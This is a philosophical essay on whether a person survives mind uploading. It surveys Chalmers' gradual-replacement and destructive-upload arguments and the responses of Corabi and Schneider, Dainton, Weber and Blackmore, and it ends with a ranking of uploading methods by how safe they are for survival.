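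Walker (2011) gives a related reply in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, based on the difference between a type and a token. A novel is a type and each printed copy is a token, so the novel survives when somebody burns a copy. Walker argues that uploading preserves a person as a type, though not as a token, and that it raises no harder problems about identity than the cases of bodily transfer that philosophers already discuss. Chalmers' twin is a difficulty for this view. The twin is the same type as Chalmers, so on this view killing Chalmers would lose nothing important as long as the twin lives, and few people in Chalmers' position would agree.

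### One per cent a month

In the optimistic argument, silicon circuits replace 1% of Dave's brain each month and do the same job. After 100 months, none of the biological brain is left.

1. Each month's Dave is the same person as the previous month's.
2. If so, the Dave of month 100 is the same person as the original.
3. So the Dave of month 100 is the original Dave.

The step from many small identities to one large one just repeatedly applies the rule that if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. To block the argument, an opponent has to say that some month's replacement kills Dave. Chalmers would then make the replacements smaller, until the opponent had to say that replacing a single neuron can kill a person.

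The argument has the same form as the puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain always leaves a heap, but removing grains one by one eventually doesn't. An opponent can therefore say that survival comes in degrees and that Dave dies slowly. If Dave loses 1% of what remains of him each month for 100 months, the final system is about 37% Dave, and if he loses 1% of the original each month, it is 0% Dave. Chalmers finds degrees of survival counterintuitive and adds that if replacing parts kills Dave slowly, the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains may be killing us too.

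Biological theorists have a better answer to that last point than Chalmers allows. When a living brain takes in new matter, the organism is maintaining itself, whereas silicon circuits take over the organism's work until no organism is left. So a biological theorist can accept that people survive the everyday replacement of their matter and still think that uploading kills them, although she would have to say roughly when they die.

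Chalmers next imagines the process going faster. If Dave survives when it takes years, it's hard to see why he wouldn't survive when it takes hours, minutes or seconds. At the limit, the replacement is instant, which is destructive uploading. Chalmers admits that the case is weaker at high speed. If the robots replace one neuron at a time while Dave is awake, his consciousness plausibly continues from each moment to the next, so there is a single stream of consciousness and, Chalmers thinks, a single person. If they replace large chunks of brain at once, the stream may break.

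He thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages preserve a person's identity. If shipwrights replace a ship's planks over several years, most people would call the result the same ship, but a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new one. He warns against relying too much on this analogy, because whether a ship is the same one seems to be partly a question about words, while whether a person survives does not.

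Chalmers' two arguments contradict each other about destructive uploading, but not about gradual uploading. Someone can hold that Dave survives a hundred months of replacement but dies if a machine copies him all at once. Weber defends this combination in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* against Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, who had argued that the two procedures are metaphysically equivalent. Weber says they differ in immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states cause its own later states. The heat of a cup of tea now largely determines how hot the same cup will be in a minute, whereas a photocopier makes the marks on one sheet cause marks on a different sheet.

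This contrast is clear for the whole brain but less clear for its parts. Each robot copies its neuron, so gradual uploading consists of billions of tiny acts of copying. Weber's position seems defensible only if a person's survival depends on the whole system continuing, rather than on what happens to each part.

Wang (2026), a philosopher at Sun Yat-sen University, describes uploading as a paradox. If the upload isn't conscious, its continued existence is pointless, and if it is conscious, the consciousness belongs to "it" and no longer to "me". The second half of the paradox needs an argument, because people who think a person can survive gradual uploading deny it.

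### Whether people can jump

In *Metaphysics of Uploading* (2012), Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider doubt that we can survive either kind of destructive uploading. They frame the question using general theories of what objects are, but their main objections don't depend on those theories. In the first objection, as Chalmers reports it, someone might be in Australia at one moment, in a biological body, and in the United States the next, as an upload, without passing through any point in between. Corabi and Schneider say that objects don't behave like this, at least if we think of them as substances.

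Chalmers replies that some objects do move discontinuously from one place to another. He says that Yale University moved from Wethersfield to New Haven in 1713. He doesn't know the exact circumstances, but finds it easy to imagine that a decree moved the university instantly. An electronic database also remains the same database when technicians copy it to a new place and delete the original.

These examples refute the claim that no object can jump, but they are poor evidence that people can. Yale moved by decree because a university's location depends largely on what people agree to. Once everyone treats the college in New Haven as Yale, there is no further question about whether the original Yale survived the move. If a parliament decreed that DigiDave was Dave, DigiDave would get the house, but Dave could still wonder on the operating table whether he was about to die. A database can have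 several copies without it mattering which is the original, because it is little more than a pattern of information, but it is disputed whether the same is true of a person.

Chalmers considers whether people might differ from universities by being fundamental, meaning that they don't consist of anything simpler. Corabi and Schneider can't claim this, because they intend their argument to work even if people are entirely physical. But the survival of an object made of smaller parts doesn't always depend on convention. An oak tree is made of cells, and if a machine in Australia destroyed one while another machine built a perfect copy in Ohio, most people would say the first oak was dead. Corabi and Schneider could hold that people are more like oaks than universities. They would then be relying on something close to a biological theory of identity, which Chalmers' examples don't address.

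On the other hand, the jump in location seems to be a distraction. Suppose surgeons destroyed Dave's brain and put the computer running his upload inside his own skull. He wouldn't have moved, but he would have nearly as much reason to worry as if the computer were in Ohio.

### Uploading to two places at once

Corabi and Schneider say that gradual uploading also involves a jump, at the "dramatic moment" when the computer assembles the data and the upload comes into existence. Chalmers thinks they have misunderstood the procedure, because no such moment occurs. A complete working system is present throughout, first 99% biological and 1% silicon, then 98% and 2%, and so on. If the silicon parts are in another country and connected by radio, the person moves there one neuron at a time. This is a good reply, though it has the odd consequence that halfway through the process, half of the person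 is in each place.

Their other objection is that someone could gradually upload a person to two locations. If gradual uploading preserves the continuity of consciousness, they argue, both uploads could have it. Presumably their point is that two different people can't both be the original, so continuity alone doesn't make either one the original.

Chalmers replies that gradually uploading someone to two places is harder than it looks, because each new part has to work together with the rest of the brain. If a second copy of a part only receives signals, it is a backup and not part of the person. If both copies drive the brain together, they most naturally count as parts of a single system. He allows that some version of the procedure might produce two independent systems, each continuous with the original. He treats that as fission, similar to slowly splitting a person's brain while they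 are awake, and says uploading adds no difficulty that fission doesn't already raise.

That seems correct, but it means Chalmers can no longer say that an unbroken stream of consciousness guarantees identity, only that it guarantees a kind of survival, which would include most of what we care about.

In 2014 Corabi and Schneider still thought that gradual destructive uploading raised the same problems as instant destructive uploading. In a piece for Nautilus, Schneider called uploading suicide rather than digital immortality.

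### Dainton on sleep

Dainton bases survival on the stream of consciousness. When you listen to a tune, each note seems to flow into the next, and on his view experiences that flow into one another in this way belong to one person. Awret says Dainton thought this approach could avoid some of the problems of Parfit's more orthodox view.

Dreamless sleep is a difficulty because it interrupts the stream of consciousness, yet we don't think a new person wakes up in the morning. Dainton's solution, as Chalmers explains it, is a broader relation called C-continuity. Your last experience last night and your first this morning are C-continuous if they would have belonged to a single stream had you been conscious in between. Your sleeping brain could have produced that stream, so you survived. A frozen and sliced brain could not have, so Dainton concludes that destructive uploading kills you but gradual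 uploading doesn't.

The test is harder to apply to very fast replacement. Suppose a machine replaced Dave's whole brain with a silicon one in a thousandth of a second while he slept. If he had been awake, his stream of experience might have continued through the replacement, or it might have ended and a very similar one begun. Nobody could tell which had happened by asking him, since he would say the same thing either way.

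Wiley (2019), in *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity*, questions whether there is a stream running through time at all for scan-and-copy to break. This objection has some force, because people know what their stream was like a minute ago only from memory, and a perfect upload would have the same memories. But Dainton can reply that the flow within a single short experience, such as hearing two notes of a tune as connected, doesn't seem to be just a memory.

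Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, discusses a proposal by the neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe that is meant to keep a person's stream of consciousness going. Surgeons would separate the halves of a brain and connect a biological half to an artificial one through an artificial version of the fibre bundle that normally joins them. If consciousness merged across this connection, as it seems to across the natural one, it might continue in the artificial half alone. According to the blog, this is more feasible than replacing every neuron. It would also be a good test of Dainton's theory. If the artificial half had none of the patient's memories, her stream of consciousness would continue in a mind that knew nothing about her life. She would apparently survive on Dainton's view but not on a psychological one.

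### Survival as it was in Eden

Dainton also found a tension in the target article. Chalmers had called continuity of consciousness our best guide to survival, but he was sympathetic to the further-fact view and to a *deflationary* view, on which there are no deep facts about survival to discover. Dainton objected that if continuity settles who survives, there are no further facts to know, and survival is perfectly real, so there is nothing to deflate.

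Chalmers answers that the best guide can still be fallible. He separates the flow of experience from who is having it, and calls the flow alone *q-continuity*. He adapts the name from Parfit's "q-memory", which is like a memory except that the experience may have been somebody else's. If souls existed and took turns, one could hear the first half of a song and another the second half, without any break in the music. Chalmers says such a swap isn't obviously inconceivable. If we can conceive of it, knowing that the stream is unbroken still leaves open who survived.

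He makes a similar point about sleep. We may not be able to infer what happened while you slept from what would have happened if you had stayed awake. If a campfire burns out overnight and someone lights another on its ashes at dawn, the two are different fires, even though the first would have lasted until morning if someone had fed it. This seems a fair challenge to C-continuity, although Chalmers is less confident about it and notes that Dainton has thought about the matter more than he has.

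Q-continuity leaves open what Chalmers calls *Edenic* survival. As with his Edenic space, he means survival as we naturally picture it, in which a self goes on existing and no other fact explains why. If there is Edenic survival, someone might survive even destructive uploading, because a law of nature could connect the self to memories and character instead of to a stream of consciousness. He admits that philosophy and science would have a hard time finding out.

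Souls could just as well be swapped in ordinary life, so the possibility of a swap is not a special reason to fear gradual uploading. Chalmers says only that continuity makes gradual uploading at least as good a way to survive as destructive uploading, and quite possibly a better one.

### Blackmore's fleeting selves

In the target article, Chalmers noted that a pessimist could take the deflationary view to mean that nobody survives even until the next moment. Blackmore, in *She won't be me*, accepts that we don't survive and finds it "rather liberating and thrilling". She thinks a human body produces a great many selves over its lifetime. Each one appears, takes itself to be the previous one, and vanishes. The selves resemble one another and hold the same opinions because the body keeps its memories, habits and skills.

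Blackmore still sees reasons to care about her later selves. They can finish projects that matter to her present self, and if she is kind now, they are more likely to be kind to people she cares about. She would also like everyone to be happy, and she is well placed to help her later selves. She therefore considers leaving the last glass of wine, because a later self will have the headache. Partway through the article, she looks out of the window and describes a new self thanking the previous one for making the coffee.

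Blackmore doubts that uploading is likely. She expects people to merge gradually with the external machines they already rely on, such as phones and search engines. On her view, whether a person would survive uploading is unimportant. If a machine can construct fleeting selves, life will seem much as it does now, and none of those selves will be her, just as her self tomorrow won't be. She thinks it matters more whether those selves will be happy.

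Blackmore shows that someone can live contentedly with this view, which many people would doubt, but she doesn't argue at length that the view is true. Her reasons for caring also leave something out. Suppose you learn that a stranger will suffer terribly tomorrow, and then that the person will be you. Most people would feel a different kind of dread at the second piece of news, even if they could do nothing to help in either case. Nothing on Blackmore's list justifies the difference. She would probably agree, and say that the difference rests on an illusion.

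### How close Chalmers comes to agreeing

Awret reports that Chalmers rejected the further-fact view of identity, but Chalmers says in the target article that he isn't sure about it. He is committed to further facts about consciousness because we are certain that we are conscious but not that we survive in the Edenic sense.

In his 2012 reply, Chalmers leaned towards a more extreme form of deflation than before. In 2010 he had suggested that biological, causal and psychological connections all give us some reason to care about our successors, but he now doubted that they do. He thought we care about these connections because we take them to be signs of Edenic survival, so the reasons lose most of their force once we stop believing in it. Special concern for one's own future would then be irrational, or at best arational, meaning neither rational nor irrational. He says that Blackmore expresses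 this view nicely, and that Prinz and McDermott also seem to hold versions of it.

But he also finds the concern "impossible to abandon", and expects it to keep playing a role in our lives, as other arational desires do. So he and Blackmore differ mostly in temperament. She says that years of practice have made the view feel natural, while he can't live by it. He adds that if people came to care about their uploaded selves as they care about their biological ones, uploading would be on a par with ordinary survival. This makes survival depend on our attitudes, much as Yale's move depended on a decree. His comparison between people and universities is quite fair if there are no deep facts about survival, but weak otherwise.

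### The safest method

Chalmers doesn't need to settle any of this to rank the methods of uploading. The table gives his verdicts in the target article.

| | Gradual uploading | Destructive or reconstructive uploading |
|---|---|---|
| If the further-fact view is true | Probably survival | Unclear |
| If the deflationary view is true | Close to as good as ordinary survival | Reasonably close to as good as ordinary survival |

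Gradual uploading does at least as well in both rows, so he calls it "certainly the safest". He would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading, but would gladly upload gradually if the alternative were to stay in an increasingly slow biological body. The ranking holds up well, because even someone who thinks that both methods kill has no reason to prefer the destructive one. But if the biological theory is true, replacing the brain over a hundred months would still kill the person, and it would be safer not to upload at all.

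Gradual uploading may also come too late for anyone alive today. They could have their brains frozen shortly after death, in the hope that a later civilisation can revive or upload them. People with enough money can already do this, and Chalmers points out that their views on identity should affect the instructions they leave. Someone who thinks uploads are only copies should ask to have the brain revived.

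The last resort is reconstruction from records, but the twin case is a problem here too. If Chalmers and his twin had identical brain scans, an upload from either scan would be exactly the same, so it's hard to believe that the choice of scan could determine which brother wakes up. Someone would also have to want to reconstruct him. Chalmers considers leaving money in a bank account to pay for it, but he doubts that our financial system will mean much after an intelligence explosion. His own plan is to write about the singularity, in the hope that our successors will reconstruct him "if only to prove me wrong".
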